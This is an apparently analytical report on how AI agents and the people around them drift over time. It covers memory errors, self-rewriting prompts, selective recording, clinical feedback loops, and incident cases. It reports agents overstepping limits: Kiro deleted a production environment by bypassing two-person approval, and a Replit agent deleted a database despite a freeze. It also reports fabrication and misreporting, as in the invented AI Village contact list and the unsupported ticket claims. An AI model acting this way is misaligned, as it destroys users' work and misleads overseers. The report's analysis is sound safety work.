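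Accurate memories can also mislead an agent. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) studied agents that had saved true facts about their users in ordinary conversation, with no attacker involved. The agents applied these facts to unrelated tasks and made more mistakes in the settings they chose when using tools. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found a case where remembered information about a user affected an answer to a factual question. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

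Feedback that rewards shortcuts can add to the harm done by misleading memories. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models memories that mixed sound and misleading entries, then tested them over three rounds, saving each answer to memory. In some runs, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution. By the third round, the models gave unsafe answers to 86% of questions with this feedback and 75% without it. In tasks that used tools, the figures were 90% and 84%.

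These comparisons within a round are more reliable than the change between rounds, because the questions differed from round to round and, in the tool tasks, two models tested without memory also got worse. The simulated user was also consistently biased, which real operators are unlikely to be.

Deleting bad memories also requires good judgement. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* tested deleting stored cases that had led to poor results. The network agent's accuracy rose from 63% to 68% when results were judged against the correct answers, but fell from 61% to 53% when a language model judged them, because the model could remove useful cases too.

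### The simulated results in *Agent Drift*

*Agent Drift*, published in January 2026, quantifies the decline that it attributes partly to agents' growing conversation history. The numbers are striking, but they all come from simulation.

The study simulated 847 workflows in which several agents worked together: 412 in office automation, 289 in financial analysis and 146 in compliance. Each workflow ran for 5 to 1,847 interactions, and the first 20 served as the baseline. The study combined 12 measures, including how consistently the agents used tools and how often people had to step in, into a stability index between 0 and 1.

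The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. Workflows that stayed above 0.85 completed 87.3% of their tasks, while those that had fallen below 0.70 completed 50.6%.

This drop is the difference between the steadiest and the least steady workflows, so it doesn't measure how far a typical workflow declined. Human interventions rose from 0.31 to 0.98 per task, but part of that increase follows from how the index is defined, since frequent interventions lower it. The paper's methods describe only simulated workflows, although its discussion of limitations mentions data from financial services, which could suggest a live study.

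The numbers depend on how the simulated agents were made to behave, so they are better treated as predictions to test than as estimates for live systems. The simulation included human approval of high-stakes decisions, but the paper doesn't describe any change in how people judged those decisions, so it does not test a feedback loop between agents and operators. The results for memory were better here than in the experiments on stored rules. Workflows with a separate long-term memory kept 21% more of their stability than those that relied on conversation history alone.

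### Getting worse without an operator

Agents can get worse while trying to improve, even without feedback from an operator. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that rewrote its own instructions. One agent read clinical notes and decided whether each reported a given symptom, others explained its errors, and others used the explanations to revise the prompt. The researchers used 200 clinician-labelled notes to develop the prompts and another 200 to test them.

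After seven rounds, the system was worse at detecting all three symptoms. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a system finds more of the true cases and raises fewer false alarms.

| Symptom | Share of notes with it | First round | Seventh round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog after COVID | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 |

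The share of true brain fog cases that the system found swung between all and none. The agents tightened the prompt to reduce false alarms and began to miss real cases, then loosened it, and false alarms rose again. This resembles the overcorrecting loop with a gain below −1. The researchers report that rarer symptoms were less stable. Brain fog did have the worst results, but performance declined more for shortness of breath, the most common of the three symptoms, than for chest pain.

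In two of the rounds, the system found no brain fog, yet its accuracy was at least 95%. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that a system that always answered "no" would be 97% accurate because only 3% of the notes reported the symptom. The same failure could go unnoticed in an alert-triage agent if real attacks are rare.

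The researchers then added a guiding agent, which told the system to change direction whenever a revision failed to help. For brain fog, the best score was 0.47 on the development notes but 0 on the test notes. The Massachusetts General Hospital summary's claim that guidance made things worse is true for brain fog, but the guided scores for the other two symptoms were higher than the unguided scores in the seventh round.

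It worked better to let all seven rounds finish and then choose the prompt with the best score on the development notes. For each symptom, that was the prompt from the first round, so none of the agents' later work was used.

The clinicians' labels stayed the same throughout, and nobody approved or corrected anything between rounds, so operators did not contribute to the decline. When a live agent that edits its own instructions gets worse, its operators may not have contributed either. To find out, a company could run a second copy of the agent without operator feedback and see whether it declines just as much.

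## How an agent's actions shape the records it is judged by

Judging an agent's accuracy requires a record of which answers were right, but the agent affects what that record contains, since the alerts it closes often get no further review. The result is selective recording, in which errors go unrecorded when nobody inspects the case.

Suppose a security triage agent handles 1,000 alerts, escalates 100 and closes 900. Analysts investigate the 100 and find 30 attacks. Another 10 attacks are among the closed alerts, which no analyst labels. The company can calculate that 70% of the escalations were false alarms, but not that the agent missed a quarter of the attacks (10 of 40), because its records show only the attacks the agent escalated. If a team uses these records to improve the agent, the only errors it will see are false alarms, and the easiest way to reduce those is to escalate less.

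### Two sites with the same fault rate

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) examines how far selective recording can skew crime data. Predictive policing software sends officers to districts with more recorded crime, where they record more crime. The paper models this as an urn of balls, with a colour for each district. The colour of each ball drawn decides where officers go, and each crime they discover there adds another ball of that colour.

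The same model applies to factory inspections. Two sites, A and B, have equal fault rates, and each starts with one fault on record. Each day an inspector visits one site, chosen at random with probability proportional to the number of faults already on record there. The inspector records any fault found at that site, and nobody records faults at the other.

The first new record is equally likely to come from either site. If it comes from A, A has two records to B's one, and the next record has a two-thirds chance of coming from A as well. The chance that both come from A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. The chance that both come from B is also one third, so the chance of one from each is one third as well. After any number of new records, every possible split between the sites is equally likely.

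A's share of inspections eventually settles, but it can do so anywhere between 0 and 1. One company in five would end up sending at least 90% of its inspections to one site, even though the two sites are equally faulty. In the earlier terms, the loop gain is exactly 1. Each new record leaves the shares unchanged on average, so an imbalance created by early luck tends neither to shrink nor to grow. A longer independent history makes a large imbalance less likely. If each site started with ten records, A's share would typically settle within about 11 percentage points of an even split.

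If faults are even slightly more common at A, its share of inspections approaches 100%. Suppose A's fault rate is twice B's. Ignoring chance, B's records grow only as the square root of A's. By the time A has 10,000 records, B has about 100 and gets 1% of the inspections, though it has a third of the faults. This policy would make sense if the company only wanted to find as many faults per visit as possible. But the file no longer measures how faulty B is, and inspectors will rarely be there to notice if B gets worse.

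Ensign and colleagues found that crimes reported by residents weaken this runaway effect but don't remove it. In the example, suppose outsiders report one fault in ten at each site, wherever the inspector goes. A's share of inspections then settles at about 92%, although A has only 67% of the faults. Even if outsiders report every fault, A's share of inspections settles at about 73%, because the inspector's finds are added to the outsiders' reports.

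### Correcting for the chance of inspection

The study's correction gives a recorded fault less weight the more likely the inspection was. If the inspector had probability p of visiting a site, a fault found there counts as 1/p faults. Each day then adds, on average, p × the fault rate × 1/p to the site's record. The p cancels, so the record grows at the true fault rate however often the inspector visits. If A is twice as faulty as B, A's share settles at two-thirds.

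Discarding some records has the same effect. With two sites, the company can keep each recorded fault with a probability equal to the *other* site's chance of a visit. If inspectors go to A 90% of the time, it keeps 10% of the faults they find at A and 90% of those at B. This changes only the software's input, so it works even when nobody can alter the software.

The correction works only if every case has some chance of inspection. If an agent closes every alert below a fixed score, those alerts have no chance, so there are no finds to reweight. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) describes the same problem in hospitals, which often use a fixed risk score to decide who gets a follow-up call. In the urn model, inspectors always have some chance of visiting the neglected site, but the triage agent's threshold can create a permanent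 blind spot on the first day, even without a runaway feedback loop. If analysts also saw a random 2% of closed alerts, each attack they found there would count as 50.

### Tests that depend on worry

Hospital records have similar gaps. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* points out that clinicians order some tests only after they suspect an illness, so having a result at all is associated with being ill. A model can learn this association and appear to predict an illness that staff already suspected.

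In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) logged every use of BEACON, a live model that warns of organ failure in intensive care at the university hospital in Bern, Switzerland. One input is blood lactate, which rises when circulation fails. Among patients who went on to deteriorate within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was under two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model's predictions depended partly on how recent the test was, so patients who had not been tested recently got low risk scores even when they were in danger.

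Developers had anticipated this problem, but their earlier tests showed only a minor effect. Those tests excluded moments when lactate or blood-pressure readings were missing, which removed many of the cases where the problem arises.

The alarms may also influence testing. Clinicians ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen control periods. If the alarms caused the extra tests, a patient with a low score would get fewer tests, and the lack of fresh results would lower the score further. Noori and colleagues caution that doctors may simply have noticed the same deterioration as the model. The Bern data therefore establish only that the score depends on testing.

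At least one other hospital model, which predicts sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), seems to depend less on what clinicians do. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Under one definition of sepsis, counting only predictions made before the first lactate order reduced the AUC to 0.75. Counting only those made before orders for blood cultures and antibiotics made little or no difference.

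### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Selective recording makes an agent look better than it is, but a successful warning can make it look worse. Suppose a model flags 200 patients, of whom 100 would die without extra care. Staff act on the warnings and save 40. The records then show 60 deaths among the 200 flagged patients, so only 30% of the warnings look correct, instead of the 50% that would have without the extra care. If staff had saved all 100, every warning would look like a false alarm.

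In security work, a correct warning can also look like a false alarm in the records. Suppose an agent warns that a password has leaked, and an analyst resets it in time to prevent a break-in. The analyst then closes the ticket as "no malicious activity found".

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated what happens when developers retrain a model on such records. They split data from about 130,000 intensive-care patients into ten periods, trained a model on one period and used it to predict deaths in the next. They then changed some of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if a warning had saved the patient, and retrained the model on the altered data.

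When 5% of correct warnings saved a patient, a single retraining cut the model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly cleared, from 44% to 27%. Average specificity over all the retrainings fell from 60% to 48%, and to 41% when half of the correct warnings saved a patient. Most of the decline came in the first one or two retrainings, after which performance roughly levelled off.

The damage is surprisingly large for so few saved lives, and they may not be its only cause. The simulation also changed 1% of correctly predicted survivals to deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of a low score. Survivors far outnumber deaths in intensive care, so at the 5% setting these changes could make up a large part of the altered data.

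Acting on one model's predictions can also distort the data used to train a different model. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that first used a model to prevent kidney injury and later trained another to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the later model's training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings worked, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data, and the new model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%. A company could have the same problem if it trains a new triage agent on tickets handled by the old one.

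ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes work published in a medical journal that year. Models lost 9–39% of their specificity after one retraining, and a later model lost 8–15%. When two models ran at once, each cut the other's effective accuracy by 1–28%, because acting on one prediction changed the patient's condition and made the other prediction outdated.

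Vaid and colleagues tried noting which predictions staff had acted on, and also tried leaving the patients concerned out of the training data. Neither fully restored performance. Chen and colleagues explain that leaving out treated patients can mislead because the remaining patients seemed not to need help, so they do not represent all patients.

Including treated patients in the evaluation can be just as misleading. Chen and colleagues prove that averaging a model's performance on treated and untreated patients can favour the worse of two models. When treatment prevents harm, this method penalises a model for giving high risk scores to the patients whom treatment helps most. A hospital could therefore reject a model because it identifies those patients well.

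### False alarms that come true

A wrong warning can also produce the outcome it predicts. In one scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a very ill patient will die, the doctor offers palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The false alarm is recorded as a correct prediction. In the security company, an analyst might lock an account that the agent has wrongly flagged. The employee then tries a dozen times to log in, and the failed attempts look like an attack.

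Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the medical case using 31,269 intensive-care records. Whenever doctors trusted a false alarm, the simulation recorded the patient as having died. The model initially raised false alarms for 20% of survivors, and when doctors trusted it completely, that rate kept climbing as the model was updated. The model flagged more and more patients but still ranked them in much the same order, so the AUC stayed about the same and a team tracking only AUC would have missed the problem.

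Retraining a model on the most recent year's data, as is commonly advised, was one of the worst methods in this simulation because recent data contained the most false labels. Earlier research had found that this method helped a model adapt to changes in a hospital's records. Including the original, uncontaminated data slowed the decline.

Doctors who trusted the model less also slowed the feedback loop. For one type of model, reducing their trust as the false-alarm rate rose helped, but the simulation based this trust on the model's errors in clean data. Doctors in a real hospital would see the contaminated outcomes, in which the false alarms look correct. Their scepticism can counteract the loop only if they have another way to learn that the model is wrong.

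Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. They built the self-fulfilling effect into the data, and Vaid and colleagues did the same with prevention, so neither simulation shows how often these effects occur in practice.

### How often warnings change outcomes

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports preliminary results from CONCERN, a later randomised hospital trial in which an early-warning system based on nurses' records reduced deaths by 35.6%. If warnings prevent more than a third of deaths, they could distort future records much more than at the lowest setting in Vaid and colleagues' simulation. But the trial did not measure the accuracy of a model retrained afterwards.

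The evidence for sepsis alerts is weaker. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, covers two non-randomised studies that linked alerts to 17–19% fewer deaths. One compared patients whose care teams responded within three hours with those whose teams did not, and teams may respond faster when a patient is more obviously ill or the ward has more staff.

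A poor model's false alarms can also be mistaken for problems that staff prevented. Noori and colleagues logged 2.9 million predictions of missed appointments at a New York health system, where staff called some patients beforehand. The model overestimated the rate of missed appointments by about ten percentage points whether or not staff had called, so successful calls cannot explain most of the error. The researchers could check this only because their records linked each prediction to any call that followed.

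### When a statement returns as evidence

Tickets and knowledge bases also contain explanations, and an agent can write one that nothing supports. Suppose the triage agent closes a ticket about an unbooked login, writing that "the session was booked by phone" although it found no such booking. An analyst preparing a guide for new staff reads the ticket and writes that support sessions are sometimes booked by phone. A second agent then summarises the guide for the knowledge base. When the next unbooked login arrives, the triage agent finds three documents that seem to justify closing the ticket, all based on its own unsupported claim.

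The three documents contain one piece of evidence at most. Suppose that closing a login and investigating it seem equally reasonable beforehand, and that a note of this kind is right 80% of the time. One note makes the odds four to one in favour of closing. Three independent notes that agree would make them 64 to one, a probability of more than 98%. Three copies of one note leave the odds at four to one, and if the agent invented the note, even that is too high. Anyone who counts documents will grow more confident each time someone repeats the claim.

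*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government in August, calls a broader form of this "shared-understanding drift". Agents in a shared environment keep adapting to each other until their common terms, habits and files no longer match the facts. Each agent may reason correctly from the information it has, so checking its steps one at a time will not reveal the problem.

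One example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked a second agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list. Other agents took the file's existence as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist, and a person finally had to stop the search.

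Reid and colleagues define this kind of drift as having no initial error, but they acknowledge that the Village case began with one. The difference affects how the records can be repaired. If a false entry started the drift, people can find it and trace its copies, but if a term's meaning has shifted a little in every ticket, there may be no single entry to remove. The case is also better evidence that agents can persist in a shared error than that people will adopt it, since the people in the Village kept objecting. The framework deals mainly with interactions between agents, so applying it to drift that passes through an analyst's guide extends its argument.

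Such errors last when nobody compares the final result with the task's real aim. Reid and colleagues call this a "task verification gap". In the invented case, the triage agent checks that its verdict fits the knowledge base, the second agent checks that its summary fits the guide, and the analyst checks that the guide fits the ticket. All three checks can pass while an intruder is using the remote-support program, because none of them tests whether the login was an attack.

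### What carries over to agents

Selective recording applies to agents most directly, because it does not depend on how a system works or whether anyone retrains it. Any agent that closes cases without review will leave some of its mistakes unrecorded. The urn's exact results do not carry over as directly. Adam and colleagues point out that the urn uses only past totals, while their model uses details of each patient. An alert-triage agent likewise reads each alert, so it may still escalate a suspicious login from a team with a clean history.

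The clinical simulations concern models that developers retrain on later outcomes. An agent that nobody retrains would not learn from the false labels through training, but the labels could still enter its memory, and its managers might narrow its role because its successful warnings look like false alarms. The effects could also be stronger with agents. A hospital model only advises staff, who may ignore it, whereas an agent with permission to lock accounts can act on every warning it raises. The agent may also write the ticket that records the result of its own action.

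### Evidence the agent did not shape

For closed alerts, independent evidence has to come from cases that someone examined regardless of the agent's decision. Analysts can investigate a random sample, which takes time but puts nobody at extra risk. Customers or other companies may also report an intrusion that the agent missed.

Warnings that prompt action are harder to check, because inspection can't show what would have happened if staff had done nothing. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that influence outcomes, describes keeping some patients on standard care regardless of what the model predicts, so that their outcomes can be used for unbiased retraining. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes setting aside some cases to test whether predictions change outcomes, and repeating the test at intervals because the answer may change. Chen and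 colleagues recommend using a randomised trial's control group where a trial already exists, and show how to reweight the treated group so that its data can be used too.

All of these methods withhold a possibly useful action from someone. A hospital may refuse to do that once it believes the warnings save lives, and a security team would be just as reluctant to leave leaked passwords unchanged. But the security team can often judge a warning by facts that were settled before anyone acted. If the agent warned that a password had leaked, analysts can check whether it was in a stolen database, even though the reset prevented any break-in. This tests whether the warning was true, but not whether an attack would have followed.

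A written claim needs a source that no agent wrote, such as the booking system's log. A second AI model is a weaker check than it seems. Reid and colleagues cite research on more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Asking another agent whether the session was booked by phone could therefore add a fourth document to the file without adding any new evidence.

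## What happened in deployed systems

Public databases of AI incidents contain only failures that somebody noticed and reported, so they have the same gap as an alert-triage agent's records. They are still among the best sources on agents in real use. Wang and colleagues drew their 695 incidents from two of these databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026.

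### Finding and coding the incidents

Many relevant records do not mention an agent in the title, so the researchers searched in three ways. They compiled a list of 98 agent products and retrieved the incidents linked to them, collected every record the databases had tagged "agentic", and searched titles for "agent" and "bot". Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They checked each against its news reports and dropped 255 because the system was not an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure did not arise between the agent and the people around it.

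They also screened a random 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had passed over, and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 228 incidents, roughly a quarter of those eligible. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the gap affects the counts more than the categories.

Two researchers derived 12 types of failure from the incidents themselves, and one incident could belong to several types. Three of the types develop over time. The last column of the table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two people coding separately agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

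| Type of failure | Incidents | User involved at each step | Agent took the lead | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural drift | 56 | 43 | 13 | 0.74 |
| Overextended authority | 44 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |
| Dependency | 54 | 49 | 5 | 0.81 |

Behavioural drift had the lowest agreement of all 12 types. This is unsurprising, since a coder has to know how the agent behaved before to recognise drift, and a news story may not include that information.

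These categories only partly match drift in the joint system of agent and people. The behavioural drift category includes Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that users pushed into racist abuse within sixteen hours of its release in 2016. Most of the dependency cases concern people who relied emotionally on companion chatbots, which is a very different problem from an analyst who stops checking an agent's logs. Only five of the 54 cases involved a system that took the lead in the work.

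### Why the counts are not rates

Behavioural drift appears in 56 of 695 incidents, or 8%. We can't calculate from this what share of agents drift, because neither database records how many agents were in use or for how long.

Drift may account for more than 8% of agent failures, because public records may underreport it. Wang and colleagues warn of a bias in this direction. Public records may favour severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English, and they rarely include failures that an organisation caught internally or never noticed. As a hypothetical example, suppose that in one year agents drift at 1,000 companies and suddenly delete something important at 100. If journalists report 1% of the drift cases and half of the deletions, a database will contain ten cases of drift and 50 deletions, even though drift was ten times as common.

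Comparisons within the table have a similar problem. The agent took the lead in most cases of overextended authority. Autonomy might be the cause, but changes in the products or in what journalists chose to cover could also explain the pattern, because the incidents span a decade and the more autonomous systems come largely from its later years.

Individual cases are more useful because some contain enough detail to trace cause and effect. The important questions are whether influence ran both ways, whether its effects accumulated, and whether cutting either path would have prevented the outcome (the cut-the-path test).

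### A shop that gave away its stock

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. According to The Decoder's article *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the agent chose the stock, set the prices, took notes and talked to customers on Slack. It lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value.

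Another Claude agent ran a vending business at the Wall Street Journal, with worse results. Over three weeks, customers repeatedly persuaded it to cut prices and give away goods. It set prices to zero, bought a live fish, and went broke. Wang and colleagues classify this as behavioural drift because the agent's departure from its profit goal was visible in its accumulated results but not in any single conversation.

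Customers clearly influenced the agent. The agent's generosity may also have changed the customers, since people who hear that a colleague got free snacks will probably ask for some too, but the published accounts do not show that requests became bolder or more frequent after each giveaway. Most of the customers were also not operators, because they were buying from the agent rather than supervising it. If there was a loop, it resembles the adversarial kind that Pagan and colleagues describe, in which people learn to exploit a system.

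Prices can also drift down without any loop. Suppose customers talk an agent into a 5% cut in the price of crisps ten times a week, and nothing pushes the price back up. After three weeks the crisps cost about a fifth of their original price (0.95^30 ≈ 0.21). This happens even if the agent is no easier to persuade on the last day than on the first and the customers have learned nothing. A rule against selling below cost would limit the losses with or without a loop, so its success would not show whether a loop had caused them.

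The shop's messages could show whether the agent's behaviour changed over time. If the agent granted a quarter of similar requests in both the first week and the third, its behaviour was stable and the losses came from repeated requests. If it granted far more in the third week, its notes or its history of earlier concessions may have made it more compliant. If customers also asked for more after seeing others succeed, the agent and its customers were influencing each other.

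Anthropic continued the experiment with later versions. *Project Vend*, a summary of the second phase, lists newer Claude models, a customer database, a view of the stock, and a second agent that acted as chief executive. By Anthropic's account, weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the second phase went on, and the business expanded to New York and London. But the company changed the system throughout, so we cannot credit any one change with the improvement. A profit also does not prove that the agent became harder to exploit, because a shop that buys its stock more cheaply can afford more giveaways. The Decoder still listed manipulation by people among the main problems.

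### Inherited access at Amazon

In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) assigned the coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person approval normally required for production changes. It decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and an AWS service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. This account comes from anonymous employees who spoke to the Financial Times, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*.

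Amazon blames the interruption on "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It says that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. It argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same thing.

According to both accounts, the access was too broad. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment, but its statement does not address whether a person fixing that bug would have chosen to.

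Neither account describes a feedback loop before the outage. The engineer's access affected what Kiro could do, but there is no sign that Kiro's earlier work had affected the engineer's access. Narrower or expiring permissions might have prevented the deletion. As far as the public evidence shows, reducing Kiro's influence on people would have made no difference. It would have mattered if the team had given Kiro such work, or stopped checking its changes, because earlier changes had gone well.

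A balancing loop may have started after the outage. The agent's mistake led Amazon to introduce several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access, which limited what could be done without a second person's approval. OpenAI made a similar correction when it withdrew the GPT-4o update after a visible failure.

Such corrections depend on people recognising the first failure, so a dispute about an earlier incident matters. Wang and colleagues describe the outage as at least the second such disruption within months. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". In another statement, quoted by The Decoder, the company said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which does not rule out an effect on an internal service. If an AI tool did cause an earlier disruption and the team left its access unchanged, the balancing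 loop failed after that incident and worked only after the later one.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website later had four high-severity failures in one week. Amazon says that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A current wiki page would have prevented the error. The influence ran one way, from wiki to tool to engineer, unless the tool's earlier advice had helped shape the page, and nothing published suggests that it had.

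### Thirty-seven minutes on Autopilot

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla drove under a truck that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Tesla's Autopilot had been steering and controlling the speed. Autopilot is more limited than most agents in this report, but it acted directly on the road while a person was supposed to supervise it.

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. The driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual warnings, according to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database. Wang and colleagues also report six audible warnings, and say that the driver had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it.

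The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) concluded that the crash probably happened because the truck driver failed to yield and the car's driver was inattentive, having relied too much on the automation. The Board added that Autopilot's design contributed to this overreliance by letting him disengage from driving for long periods.

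The driver and the car probably influenced each other. Months of uneventful trips gave the driver reasons to trust the car, and as he watched the road less, more of its decisions took effect unsupervised. Removing either influence might well have prevented the crash. If the driver had paid as much attention as on his first day with the system, he would have had a better chance of seeing the truck in time. If Autopilot had worked only while he was attentive, his inattention could not have left it in sole control of the car.

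Of the cases here, this one comes closest to a reinforcing loop that builds up over months, but the evidence for a gradual buildup is weak. The detailed figures cover only the last trip, and the driver may have had his hands off the wheel from the first week. Wang and colleagues call his reliance a habit built over months, which is plausible, but a record of when his hands were on the wheel during earlier trips would be much stronger evidence than his videos.

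There was also a faster loop within the trip, in which the car displayed a warning whenever it did not detect his hands. He apparently responded enough to keep Autopilot running, since it was designed to slow the car to a stop if the driver ignored a full sequence of warnings. If he touched the wheel only in response to the seven visual warnings, each touch lasted less than four seconds on average. The warnings got him to touch the wheel but did not get him to pay attention. The NTSB listed the use of substitute measures of driver engagement, such as touching the wheel, among its main safety concerns.

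The Board also concluded that drivers could keep misusing such systems unless the systems operated only in the conditions they were designed for (Goldin, *NTSB Cites Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards*). Tesla changed Autopilot after the crash, but in March 2019 another Tesla with Autopilot engaged hit a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver (NTSB, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*).

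### Waymo's queue for human help

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The employee advises the car but does not drive it (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Waymo (2026) says in its filing to the state regulator that a car waits until someone answers.

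The city's account is in the SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on records from the fire, police and emergency services. The two filings together give this sequence:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
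| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car blocks its way and it arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars | SFMTA |

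Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights during the first hours. The car that blocked the road at the substation does not disprove this, because it was only one car in the fleet and may have stopped for another reason.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car continued by itself. The company cautions that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Most crossings at dark signals also went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

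The cars' requests lengthened the queue for remote staff, and slow answers left some cars standing at intersections. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo said at a public hearing in March that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. The overload therefore also slowed the removal of stranded cars.

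It is less certain that the loop enlarged itself. Waiting cars added to congestion, which may have trapped other Waymo cars and produced more requests. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis in pictures of the jams were blocking others. He speculates that poor management of the queue could make delays spiral.

An invented example shows how much that would matter. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 22 arrive. The backlog grows by two a minute and reaches 120 after an hour, when a new request waits six minutes. Now suppose the staff work just as fast, but every 50 waiting cars trap enough others to produce one extra request a minute. After an hour the backlog is about 230 and the wait is nearly 12 minutes.

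Cutting either path would have prevented most of these delays. With fewer requests from the cars, the staff could have kept up. If the cars had been able to cross safely without an answer, or at least pull out of the way, a slow answer would not have left them in the road. Waymo's fixes mainly reduce requests. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars more information about the traffic lights, and an alert warns staff when requests suddenly rise.

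The jam developed within hours, so it was closer to a sudden overload than to drift. But the policy behind it had gradually become less suitable, apparently because the fleet had outgrown it. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and they worked during smaller power cuts. After the blackout, the company said it was adapting them to its current scale. We cannot tell how far the fleet had outgrown the checks, because Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has relative to the size of its fleet.

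### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's production database, although the founder had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent not to make any. Wang and colleagues class this as insufficient control. They distinguish instructions in a prompt, which the agent weighs along with other requests, from technical restrictions, which can make an action impossible.

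The deletion was a serious failure but not drift. The accounts describe no gradual change in the agent's behaviour, in the founder's checking or in the agent's permissions, and an agent that could write to the database could have deleted it on its first day. Removing write access would have prevented the deletion without affecting any feedback loop.

As with the nine-second database deletion, drift could still have made the failure more likely, for example if the founder had let the agent disobey smaller instructions or had given it more access after a run of good work.

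### What incident reports usually omit

Most incident reports focus on the system and the harm. Wang and colleagues note that neither database records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether a person had to approve anything, or whether anyone could undo the result. These details would help explain a single failure. Identifying drift also requires a history of how people reviewed the agent's work, earlier near misses, and changes to the agent's permissions.

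A review history for Kiro would show how often a second person had examined the agent's changes, and whether those reviews had become rarer or faster. The AI Incident Database entry instead collects press coverage, a blog post and Amazon's reply. These show what the parties disagree about, but not how the team's habits had changed before December.

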